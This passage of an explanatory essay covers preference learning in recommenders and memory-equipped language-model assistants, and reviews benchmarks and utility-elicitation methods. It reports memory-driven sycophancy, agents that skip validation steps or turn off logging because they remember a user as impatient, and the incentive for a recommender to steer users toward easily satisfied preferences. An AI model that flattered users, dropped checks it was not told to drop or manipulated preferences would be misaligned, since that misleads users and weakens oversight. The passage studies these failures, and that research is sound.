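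*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) later formalized this distinction. Roughly, a learning process is unriggable if the agent can't shift its average conclusion, and uninfluenceable if it learns about a fact that the agent can't affect. With a riggable process, the agent may even accept a guaranteed loss under every possible reward function to push its learning in a convenient direction. An unriggable process can still be manipulated, as with the coin toss. Uninfluenceable processes are safer but require a lot of work in advance. For instance, if the agent learns by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent".

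Christiano's reply works if the user's preferences don't depend on the agent's actions, but that may not be true of a recommender. If months of short videos can turn a user who wants to learn into one who wants to relax, preferences do depend on what the agent does, whatever the designer assumes. An agent designed to ignore this has no incentive to change people, though it may change them anyway, as the short-sighted recommender did. If the designer does account for it, they have to say which preferences count, because an agent that aims to satisfy whatever preferences people end up with has an incentive to steer them toward preferences that are easy to satisfy.

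### If the recommendation created the preference

By June, the former learner enjoys short videos and would choose them over a documentary. The recommender has no regret by their current preferences, but it loses them 10 every night by their January preferences. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. The usual explanation is that these systems estimate what people prefer and then recommend items that are good for them, which treats satisfying preferences as the measure of welfare. We can't use that explanation to judge the former learner's case without first deciding which preferences matter and why.

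Judging a recommender by the user's initial preferences is too strict. Few people would say that a music service harmed a listener by suggesting opera until they came to love it. Using the final preferences instead is too lenient, since any change that left people content would pass. The random baseline that Carroll and colleagues use avoids both extremes, but there is no obvious reason to give special authority to tastes formed by random items. The choice of standard matters more if Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, is right that recommendation algorithms influence who people are as well as what they do.

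*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites an argument by Wagner and colleagues that algorithms change what they are supposed to measure, and responds by setting out conditions under which a system should recommend more cautiously or not at all. That is sensible when the system can't distinguish a preference the user already had from one it created, although a feed that fills automatically always has to show another item, so recommending nothing isn't an option there.

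If enough short videos would turn anybody into a relaxer, then a user who is happy with the videos in June would have been just as happy whether the agent's inference in January was right or wrong. Their satisfaction may be real, but under any theory of welfare, it isn't evidence that the inference was correct.

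## How language-model assistants misuse remembered preferences

A recommender that learns from clicks can store its beliefs about the user as numbers. A language-model assistant usually stores them as sentences, such as "The user is allergic to peanuts", and retrieves some of them for each new request. These sentences are easy to use, but they omit much of the information a Bayesian agent would have about its own beliefs.

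### From a conversation to a stored sentence

An assistant with long-term memory typically works in four steps.

1. A language model reads a conversation and extracts facts about the user. In an example from Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, someone asks for help polishing an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy.
2. The system stores the fact as text.
3. When the user makes a new request, the system searches the store for related memories.
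4. It adds the best matches to the prompt, where they can affect the answer or any tool call the assistant makes, such as a booking.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, explain that most systems search by similarity of meaning. A separate model turns the request and each memory into vectors, q and m, and the system picks the memories with the highest cosine similarity:

S(q, m) = q·m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

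A high similarity score means that the memory and the request are about similar things, not that the memory should influence the answer. An important memory may also score low. For example, a pollen allergy should affect the plan for a spring picnic, but a request for picnic ideas may not look much like a remark about sneezing.

Like a posterior, the store of remembered preferences summarises past evidence about the user for use in later decisions. The language model also supplies something like a prior. When Feng, Ma and Chersoni gave GPT-4o-mini the raw conversations, it acted more often on preferences that fitted demographic stereotypes than on those that went against them. Adding a dedicated memory system reversed this pattern.

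A stored sentence usually records a single conclusion, with no probability, scope or date, whereas a posterior gives a probability to every θ the agent considers possible. After the tired learner's three evenings of short videos, for example, an assistant might store "The user prefers short videos". If it later treats that sentence as certain, it will recommend short videos without asking, although the right posterior still favours the documentary. If it shortens "I want to learn more this month" to "The user wants to learn more", it loses the time limit.

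A language model could interpret a remembered preference with suitable caution, and some systems store more than the preference itself. MemOS, for instance, tracks where a memory came from and how long it has existed. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether assistants use their memories sensibly.

### How memories lead to bad actions

An assistant may store a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Someone who scrolls past a gardening video may dislike gardening, or may just be busy. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with skipped posts in *PersonaMem-v3* and require repeated evidence before they add a preference to a user's profile. An explicit action such as a like counts for one point, and an implicit one such as a long view counts for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. These thresholds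 prevent conclusions based on only a few actions, but a repeated action can still be misread, so the tired learner could still end up with a profile that lists a preference for short videos.

A memory can also be true but irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The memory and the request are both about audio, so the assistant's memory search retrieves the preference and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

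A remembered preference may be out of date. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to start recording the user's "usual morning workout". The user used to run most mornings but had switched to cycling over the past month, and the agent started recording a run.

Sometimes an assistant treats a mild preference as a rule. Suppose it remembers that someone likes aisle seats, and books a flight with a six-hour layover because the direct flight has only window seats left. The memory is relevant and current, but the assistant has given it too much weight.

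Finally, an assistant may guess a detail that only the user knows. When Ning and colleagues' simulated user wanted a ride "with friends", one agent assumed a group of at most four and booked a car with one seat too few for the five people. The agent could not have learned from past rides how many friends were coming that day.

Ignoring a useful memory can be just as harmful. In Feng, Ma and Chersoni's example, the assistant correctly stores a peanut allergy but later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

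### Using too much and too little

Feng, Gan and colleagues built a benchmark called RPEval to test whether a model can identify when a memory applies. GPT-4.1 generated everyday requests and accompanying preferences, and human annotators checked a final set of 953 examples. For each example, the model must classify whether the preference should have no effect on the answer ("ignore"), guide it ("support") or determine it ("dominate"). The table shows how often people and models chose the right label.

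| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models were bad at ignoring memories that didn't apply, even though they were prompted to judge whether each one did. When a request came with several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, while no model did so more than 6% of the time.

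Feng, Gan and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring memories, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and the smallest one did worst in the table. They propose that the cause is "attraction bias", a model's tendency to reuse and amplify words already in its context as it writes. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant memories made words such as "lively" and "reunion" more probable and pushed the answer towards a party theme. This could explain much of what goes wrong in written answers, but it explains less about the results in the table, where the models only had to choose a label.

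Feng, Ma and Chersoni studied the opposite failure. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 synthetic people, and tested each preference in two ways. First, they asked a question to check directly whether the system remembered the preference ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). Second, they gave the system a task where the preference should matter, without mentioning the preference. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer took better account of the preference than an answer from the same model without any memory.

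The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it had the full conversations in its prompt and 54.6% when it used Mem0, which extracts short facts from them. The systems were least likely to act on health preferences, where a mistake could do the most harm. Recall was also poor for preferences that users had mentioned only in passing. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 56.1% of these, compared with 99.5% of those stated outright.

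The researchers then examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Putting the relevant conversation in the prompt fixed 31% of them, which suggests that the search had missed that conversation. Stating the preference in a short sentence fixed another 53%, and the remaining 16% failed even then. A short sentence therefore makes a preference easier to act on, but it may do the same for preferences that are irrelevant or outdated.

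The two benchmarks reward different behaviour. In Feng, Ma and Chersoni's task, the preference always matters, so an assistant that used every memory would do well. The same assistant would fail every RPEval case where it should ignore the memory. A designer who measured only one of these failures, neglecting relevant memories or using irrelevant ones, could easily make the other worse.

### Flattery and tool calls

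Zhang and colleagues compared six language models without memory to the same models using four memory systems. The comparison included OpenClaw, a personal agent that can also operate other software. In the part of the study with honest users, every stored memory was true and came from ordinary conversation.

One test measured sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's stored beliefs when the request calls for an objective answer. Another tested tool calls, where a memory about someone's impatience might lead the agent to skip a validation step or turn off logging in an unrelated work task. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 5 for how badly the memory had distorted it, and high scores counted as failures. The table averages the failure rates across the six models.

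| | No memory | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 19% | 42% | 40% | 45% | 44% |
| Tool calls | 39% | 70% | 75% | 76% | 61% |

(Zhang and colleagues summarise the sycophancy result as a rise from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%, which is slightly lower than the average of their figures for individual models.)

Models often choose poor settings even without memory, failing 39% of the time, so only the increase above that rate can be attributed to memory. The increase is still large, and is largest for some of the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 22.9% of the tool-call tests without memory and between 77.1% and 91.4% with it. MemOS did no better than the others, so tracking a memory's origin and age isn't enough if the model doesn't use that information well.

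The choice of language model affected sycophancy more than the choice of memory system did. GPT-5.1 failed at most 8.5% of the sycophancy tests with any of the four memory systems, while Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, failed at least 76.5%. An assistant can therefore have a memory without being highly sycophantic.

### When the assistant has the whole record

Some of these errors might occur because reducing a conversation to one sentence loses information. Ning and colleagues' benchmark can test this because it gives agents the user's full, dated activity log. The log covers 3,051 events in the life of one fictional person across 26 apps on a simulated iPhone. The agents have to complete 130 tasks that leave out details. They can infer some of these details from the log but can get others only by asking a simulated user.

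Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven agents. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. The researchers read the failed runs of two other agents and found at least one personalization error in 89% of the failed runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 84% for Qwen3.8-27B. These two agents mostly failed because they made the wrong choice for the user, not because they couldn't operate the phone.

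The agents usually didn't ask for details that only the user could supply. Opus 5 asked for 44% of them, and the others asked for at most 26%. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then found reasons to guess instead. In other cases, the agent didn't notice that it had a choice to make. For example, when the user wanted a round trip "for a few days coming up", one agent accepted the dates the app had already filled in.

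Giving an agent more of the log helped it infer preferences but not identify missing information. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 33.6% of the details unavailable to it when it had no log, and 21.2% when it had the full log. This resembles the agent that stops asking after seeing too many of the tired learner's evenings, although here the model may be treating a long log as a complete one.

Ning and colleagues chose answers that differed from the apps' default values where they could, so that an agent wouldn't succeed by accident. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether agents notice missing information, but it overstates how often accepting a default would hurt a real user, since many defaults are sensible.

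PersonaMem-v3 has a better claim to realism because it starts from more than a million real social-media events. However, its 200 users are synthetic. To protect privacy, each user's history is drawn from the pooled activity of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then writes a personality, messages and conversations to fit that history. An apparent change in a user's tastes could therefore come from mixing several people's activity.

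Jiang and colleagues test whether assistants use preferences well and whether they hold back when they should. They count it as a failure if an assistant relies on an expired preference, reveals something private or says something like "I know you like X". Separate memory systems made assistants more efficient, but their effect on such over-personalization varied by model, sometimes reducing it in one and increasing it in another. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who compared memory with no information about the user, whereas Jiang and colleagues also tested models given the whole history without a separate memory system.

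PersonaMem-v3 scores its feed recommendations by whether the assistant gives a high rank to a post the user later engaged with. This scoring doesn't need a model to judge the answer, but it treats engagement as the goal, so it can't detect the harm to someone like the tired learner.

### Can a model judge the result?

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to judge answers. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, tested how well models do this. They wrote 403 scenarios and paired a good response to each with one containing a deliberate error. In one scenario, a user first insists on online-only options and later prefers hybrid ones. The judging model receives the conversation and a response, then classifies the response as using the user's information correctly, too little or too much.

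People recognised 94.4% of the responses that used too little remembered information, compared with 63.9% for the best automated judge reported on the same examples. The judges often mistook the problem for its opposite, labelling 26.6% of these responses as using too much. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation barely helped, so the judges' main difficulty was probably deciding how much the information should matter.

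The table shows how four of the judges did on the full set. The middle column covers responses that treated a soft preference as a rule. For those responses, Liu and colleagues counted either kind of error verdict as correct.

| Judge | All errors recognised | Soft preference treated as a rule | Good responses wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 42.6% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 27.7% | 12.2% |
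| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 25.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 10.6% | 2.5% |

A judge that answered "too much" every time would recognise 67.7% of the errors, more than any of these four, but it would also fault every good response. The error-recognition rate therefore can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. The middle column suggests that benchmarks with judges like these will miss most cases where an assistant applies a mild preference too rigidly.

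Judging an assistant's response is easier when the judge is given the correct answer. Ning and colleagues gave their judge the user's true preferences and a list of criteria, and it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the agents under test, but Gemini 3.7 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts. RPEval's judge was also given the right label, and it agreed closely with people. These scores are probably sound measures of whether an assistant did what the researchers decided was correct, but those decisions may be debatable. When Liu and colleagues asked people how much influence each piece of user information should have, 13.7% of the answers people agreed on differed from the benchmark's.

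Synthetic users also limit the results, because the researchers chose how often an irrelevant memory or a missing detail would come up. A failure rate of 80% on such cases is therefore a poor guide to how often real users would encounter these failures. Feng, Gan and colleagues collected failures from a large commercial assistant, which shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but their collection contains only failures, so it cannot be used to work out how common they are.

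### What the fixes cost

Instructing the model to judge whether each memory applies doesn't work well. In Feng, Gan and colleagues' tests, this instruction left accuracy on RPEval at about 40% and reduced accuracy on the commercial assistant's failures from 55% to 24%.

They had more success with a method called RP-Reasoner, which asks how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the memory to count:

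P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory)

Suppose a user who likes strong rhythms wants them in 70% of their requests for audio. They ask for "something to help me sleep" in 1% of those requests and 10% of their other requests. When they ask for help sleeping, the probability that they want strong rhythms is therefore 0.007/(0.007 + 0.03), or about 0.19, so the assistant should set the remembered preference aside.

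RP-Reasoner ranks the possible intents by each of the two factors instead of calculating these probabilities, then adds the ranks and breaks ties at random. In this example, which has only two intents, the ranks would tie and the method would choose at random. Even so, it raised accuracy to 52% on RPEval and 83% on the commercial failures. It sometimes ignored memories it should have used, though Feng, Gan and colleagues report that this was uncommon. The commercial test can't measure how many good answers the method would spoil, because the test included only bad answers.

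Zhang and colleagues' remedy is MemGate, a small neural network that adjusts the similarity scores before any memory reaches the language model. They trained it on 1,640 synthetic examples, each containing a request, one suitable memory and one unsuitable memory. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini with OpenClaw.

| | Without MemGate | With MemGate |
|---|---|---|
| Memories affecting unrelated tasks | 27.0% | 3.5% |
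| Sycophancy | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Tool-call failures | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Failures to use a helpful memory | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Score on questions about long conversations | 38.9 | 40.8 |
| Score on the open-domain questions among them | 22.8 | 16.9 |
| Median search time | 1.47 s | 1.59 s |

MemGate nearly eliminated irrelevant memories and mostly made useful ones easier to find. But it did worse on open-domain questions, which shows that it can also filter out memories the assistant needed. It hardly reduced sycophancy, probably because a user's stored belief about a subject is relevant to questions about that subject. The assistant needs to know what the user believes without treating that belief as the answer.

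Asking first has a more obvious drawback, because the agent also asks more unnecessary questions. Ning and colleagues added a stage in which the agent looked for missing details and asked about them before it started. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and it asked about 85.0% of the details that only the user knew, up from 25.7%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. It made about one unnecessary request per task, compared with one in every six or seven tasks before. Whether the higher success rate justifies the extra requests depends on how much interruptions bother the user. The agent's accuracy on details it could have inferred from the log did not improve, staying at about 74%.

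Letting users correct an assistant's memories helps when a memory is false or outdated. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and can read memories from ordinary text files, so its user could in principle open a file and delete the wrong sentence. This wouldn't help the person who asked for sleep music, because the stored sentence is true. They do like a strong rhythm, and would have to add when that preference applies.

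## Testing the policy with the user's own utility judgements

After three openings, the agent that misreads the tired learner expects an evening of short videos to be worth 7.9. The learner rates it 0. The designer can't find this error with the agent's own model, which values the documentary at only 4.1. Simulating a thousand more evenings with that model would give 7.9 again. Checking the policy requires evidence from outside the model, most directly the user's judgement of how good each outcome was.

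### Predicted and rated utility

The value of a policy to a user is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by how probable the policy makes it:

V(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) · U(outcome)

Here U is the user's own utility. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013) applies this formula to prenatal testing, where some tests are inaccurate and others can cause a miscarriage. Two patients with the same medical history face the same probabilities, but they may want different tests because they value the outcomes differently. If an adviser uses the wrong utilities, the patient's loss is the value of the best strategy minus the value of the recommended one, both calculated with the patient's true utilities.

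One rating of 0 doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the agent still gives the user a 1 in 65 chance of being a learner, so an occasional zero is consistent with its model. A designer can learn more by pooling ratings from many users who have opened short videos three evenings running. If learners are generally tired, about 40% of these users are learners, and the average rating for short videos will be 4.8 instead of the 7.9 the agent's model predicts. Among 20 such users, we would expect eight zeros. If the agent's model were right, the chance of three or more zeros would be about 0.3%.

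A gap like this exposes misspecification but doesn't show where the error is. The choice model, the prior, or the utilities the agent assumes for each kind of user may be wrong. The optimizer's curse can also produce a gap. A policy can be poor even when there is no gap. An agent that correctly predicted 4.8 and played short videos anyway would pass this check, although the documentary would have averaged 6.4. The designer therefore has to compare each policy's results with those of other policies as well as with its own forecast.

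### Ratings, comparisons and gambles

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists non-behavioural feedback as one of the field's open problems. Decision analysts have worked on eliciting people's utilities for much longer and have several methods for doing it.

The quickest method is to ask the user for a rating, such as a number from 0 to 10 at the end of the evening. But people use the numbers differently, and the step from 2 to 4 may not mean as much to someone as the step from 8 to 10. Pairwise comparisons are easier for the user, who only says which of two evenings was better. They don't show how much better it was, though, and an agent needs to know that to weigh a learner's loss of 10 against a relaxer's loss of 4.

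The standard gamble measures strength by asking what risks a person would take. Call the best possible evening 10 and the worst 0. The user then compares some middling evening, for certain, with a gamble that gives the best evening with probability π and the worst otherwise. If the user is indifferent when π is 40%, the middling evening is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

An expected-utility calculation needs this number, but Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, consider the question practically impossible to answer with confidence. They prefer a yes-or-no version, such as "Would you rather have this evening, or a 50% chance of the best one and otherwise the worst?" Someone who takes the gamble values the evening at 5 or less. The next question can offer a 25% chance, and four answers narrow the range from 10 points to about 0.6.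 The questions get harder as the range shrinks, because the two options become almost equally attractive.

### The arbitrary zero and unit

The 0 and the 10 on the utility scale are conventions. They make no difference when the user is known, but the unit matters when the agent has to weigh one possible user's utility against another's.

Suppose a designer elicits utilities from learners and relaxers separately, asking each group only about the two options in the example and scoring its preferred option 10 and the other 0. Learners' utilities stay at 10 for the documentary and 0 for short videos. Relaxers' utilities change from 8 to 10 for short videos and from 4 to 0 for the documentary. The threshold for recommending the documentary rises from 2/7 to 1/2, so at p = 0.4 the agent switches to short videos. The recommendation changes even though nobody's preferences have, because the new scale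 raises a relaxer's loss from the wrong recommendation from 4 to 10, the same as a learner's.

The usual remedy is to have everyone judge the same two reference outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues put the patient's own death at 0, following a common practice that presumes death to be equally bad for everyone. A recommender has no natural worst outcome like this. It could ask all its users to judge a wasted evening and the best evening they can remember, but it would be assuming, without measuring, that these are worth the same to different people.

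How a person uses the rating scale also affects the check on the agent's forecasts. A relaxer who never rates anything above 6 will give a rating at least 2 points below the predicted 8, even if the agent's model is perfect. Comparing one person's ratings of different options is safer, since a habit of rating everything low affects them all.

### Asking only what the decision needs

Collecting a full set of utilities takes a lot of work and is seldom necessary. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to escape the Wisconsin winter for somewhere warm with good diving, a short journey and a low price. Without knowing how the person weighs these four things, an assistant can discard any holiday that is worse than another on all of them. It then asks only about the trade-offs that separate the remaining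 holidays, such as diving against travel time.

That shortcut is sound if overall utility is a weighted sum of the separate qualities. It can fail when the value of one quality depends on the level of another, as Ha and Haddawy show with an example that fits a recommender. Suppose a user wants evenings that are both informative and relaxing, so that the utility of an evening is its score for informativeness multiplied by its score for relaxation.

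| Kind of evening | Informative | Relaxing | Utility | Frequency under plan A | Frequency under plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sitcom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Light documentary | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Plan A has a higher average than plan B on each quality (1/2 against 5/12) but a lower average utility (0 against 1/18). A recommender that collected separate ratings for "informative" and "relaxing" and added them up would choose plan A, which never gives this user a good evening.

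When an agent knows utilities only within bounds and has no trustworthy probabilities for them, it can use minimax regret. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define this in three steps:

1. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the most that x′ could be better by, under any utility function that fits the user's answers so far.
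2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option.
3. The agent picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the second step as letting an adversary choose the user's utility function from those still possible. For example, the user's answers so far might have given these bounds for the documentary, the short videos and the 20-minute documentary that is worth 7 to everyone.

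| Option | Utility lies between | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4 and 10 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Short videos | 0 and 8 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| 20-minute documentary | 7 and 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

The agent plays the 20-minute documentary, knowing that the user's regret can't exceed 3. It can use the same numbers to choose its next question. If it asks whether the full documentary is worth more than 7, it should play the full one after a yes and the short one after a no, and either answer reduces the maximum regret to 1. Asking whether short videos are worth more than 4 would leave the maximum regret at 3 whatever the answer. *UCP-Networks* (2013) proposes choosing questions by how much they reduce minimax regret, while counting the burden each question puts on the user.

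Minimax regret protects the tired learner because it doesn't use the clicks. However often this user opens short videos, the bounds don't change and the agent keeps playing the 20-minute documentary. The learner loses 3 and a relaxer loses 1. Ignoring the clicks is wasteful when they are good evidence. Even if 99% of users in some group are relaxers, the rule still allows for the user being in the other 1%. Braziunas and Boutilier recommend minimax regret when information about the probabilities is hard to get, as it is when the designer distrusts the choice model.

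### Judging an outcome before and after living with it

All these methods assume that people know how good an outcome would be for them. Hui and Boutilier tested what happens when people can try an outcome before judging it. They used a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests ways to highlight a phrase. The outcomes were 18 combinations of suggestion quality, number of icons and how much help the user needed.

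Thirteen people answered yes-or-no gamble questions about the toolbar from descriptions and screenshots. Another eight tried both options in each question, doing ten highlighting tasks with one fixed kind of toolbar and ten with a random mixture of the best and the worst, and then said which they preferred. The first procedure took half an hour, and the second took two hours over two sessions.

The average utilities in the two groups differed significantly (p < 0.01). People who had used the toolbar generally valued its help more, including help that was only partly right. The result is fragile because the experiment covered 18 outcomes with only 21 people, and only one outcome differed significantly on its own. Hui and Boutilier believe the experienced utilities are closer to people's true preferences, but say their experiment can't establish this. The long procedure tired people, which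 may also have affected their answers.

A compromise put a training session and five hands-on questions before the imagined ones. It took an hour, and the resulting utilities were close to those of the people who had tried everything. A training session alone had the opposite effect. It seems to have shown people the nuisance of reading through icons but not the benefit of good suggestions over many tasks. A recommender that plays a two-minute clip before asking for a judgement may have the same problem with a documentary that starts slowly.

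### Judging a policy that nobody has deployed

Ratings after the event cover only what the recommender played. To find out how a different policy would do, the designer can add some randomness and reweight the results. Suppose the app plays a documentary at random on 10% of evenings and short videos on the rest, and the user rates every evening. The estimated value of a new policy is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ [P(action | new policy) / P(action | old policy)] · rating

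where N is the number of evenings. For a policy of always playing documentaries, each documentary evening gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, because it stands in for ten evenings. The short-video evenings get a weight of 0.

Suppose a learner rates every documentary 10, and the app happens to play 10 documentaries in 100 evenings. The weighted ratings add up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and dividing by 100 gives 10, the correct value for always playing documentaries. The estimate for always playing short videos is 0. Neither estimate depends on the agent's beliefs about learners and relaxers, so a wrong choice model can't distort them.

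The estimate has high variance. By chance, the app might play only 6 documentaries in those 100 evenings, making the estimate 6, or it might play 14, making the estimate 14. The standard deviation of the estimate is 3, even though the ratings are all identical. After ten evenings it is 9.5, and there is a 35% chance that the app has played no documentaries, which makes the estimate 0. Getting the standard deviation below 1 takes about 900 evenings from one user, or fewer from each if the designer pools similar users.

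Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N removes this noise, because the estimate becomes a plain average of the documentary ratings. The weights still matter when the odds of playing a documentary vary. Suppose the learner rates documentaries 6 on weekdays and 10 at weekends, and the app plays them on 10% of weekdays but half of weekend days. The plain average would be about 8.7, since most of the documentaries came at weekends. Weighting the weekday ratings by 10 and the weekend ones by 2 gives the correct average for a whole week, about 7.1.

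Such corrections don't help with long sequences. If people enjoy documentaries more after seeing several, the designer needs records of several in a row. With a 10% chance of a documentary each night, the chance of seven in a row is one in ten million, so such a week would carry a weight of ten million. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) notes that evaluating a policy from another policy's records often needs a great deal of data and gives high-variance estimates. The designer can play more documentaries, but each one leaves a relaxer 4 worse off. Missing ratings are another weakness, because if people close the app without answering after a bad evening, the average will be too high for every policy.

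### From answers to a policy

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) turn people's comparisons into a score for a policy. They asked people to compare results for the whole transplant system, described by six measures such as years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Earlier work asked which of two patients should get an organ, which they argue is the wrong question because it is about the means. A recommender could likewise ask its user which of two months went better rather than which film it should have picked.

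The 26 participants compared an average of 40 pairs of such descriptions each, while an algorithm narrowed down the weights each person gave to the six measures. Each participant then compared ten more random pairs to test the result.

| How the researchers counted a match | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| Margin of 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Margin of 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

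With a margin, a wrong prediction counts as a match if the fitted utilities of the two descriptions are within that margin of each other. Forgiving mistakes about near-ties is reasonable because they do little harm, but a margin can only raise the score. So the 93.6% score with a margin is evidence that large errors were rare, and the 80.0% score without one is a better estimate of how often the fitted weights predict what someone will say.

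A weighted sum also did at least as well as the alternatives. For the thirteen participants who had explained their choices in words, it predicted 82.3% of the held-out answers. Language models given the explanations and the earlier answers predicted at most 79.2%.

Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged everyone's weights and used them to score policies on a simulation of transplants in 2019. Current American policy scored 66% of what perfect foresight would have achieved. A simple rule that maximises years of life gained scored 92%, and a policy they trained on the averaged utilities scored 95%. The gap between current policy and the simple rule is large enough to remain even if the weights contain a good deal of error. The simple rule and the trained policy differ by only 0.011 on the utility scale, much less than the 0.1 margin allowed in the validation, so this difference is of little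 use for predicting which of the two a given participant would choose.

The study's participants did not judge the finished policies. The study used the same utilities for training and scoring, and the participants came from academic communities, not transplant waiting lists. Showing them unlabelled simulated results from both policies would have been a more direct test. An average is also the wrong standard for a personal recommender. The mean weight on waiting-list survival was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so a policy that suits the average could suit many individuals badly.

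### Can users tell whether a change helped?

Asking people to judge a whole policy has its own difficulties. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a new policy that fit those corrections better. In a group that got every update automatically, only 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score over 18 grids.

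The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. Some watched on the familiar grid where they had just made their corrections, and others on a grid where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of those who saw the grid with the largest score difference chose correctly, but only 42.0% of those who saw the familiar grid did, less than the 50% expected from guessing. On the familiar grid, the agent had often fixed the mistake the person had pointed out, and its new mistakes were elsewhere. Yet people who saw the familiar grid were the most likely to say that the demonstration helped them see what their feedback had changed.

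A recommender can cause the same error if it answers a complaint about Tuesday's feed by showing how that feed would look under the new policy. It should show evenings on which the old and new policies differ. Finding the right evenings is harder than finding the revealing grid in the experiment, because Solomon and colleagues knew the true scoring rule and used it to choose the grid. They also told participants what each ball was worth, so the study measures whether people can apply given utilities to a policy. People who have to work out their own utilities may do worse.

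Users may also turn down a good change because it is too much work to assess. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by adding a penalty to the usual choice formula:

P(accept) = σ(κ · [gain − ρ · g(distance)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and κ has the same role as β. ρ measures how hard it is for the user to evaluate something far from what they have now. In one of the paper's illustrations, the gain equals the distance, the penalty is half the distance squared, and κ is 1. The acceptance rates below follow from these settings.

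| Distance from the current state | Gain to the user | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |

This user almost always rejects the best proposal, and an agent that left out the penalty would take the rejection as strong evidence of dislike. In simulations where evaluation was difficult, an assistant that allowed for the penalty and planned two proposals ahead got users to their preferred goal 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for one that considered only the next proposal. The extra planning brought no benefit when evaluation was easy. The simulated users followed the formula exactly and no people took part, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Still, a designer who wants a reliable judgement of a new policy would do better to propose changes to a single evening than to a whole month.

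### A short test for alignment

Measuring a policy's value takes many ratings, but sometimes a designer only needs to know whether the policy is good enough. Brown and colleagues compare checking this to a driving test, which a person can give to any agent using few questions. They call a policy ε-aligned if, from every starting point, its value under the person's utilities is within ε of the best achievable, and exactly aligned if ε is 0.

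The test can be short because it doesn't have to discover everything the agent values. For a learner choosing among the documentary, the short videos and the 20-minute documentary, the agent passes if it ranks the documentary strictly above each of the other two, so two comparisons are enough. The designer doesn't need to know which option it ranks second. The ranking must be strict because an agent that valued everything at 0 would also rate the documentary at least as good as the others, and might then play any of them.

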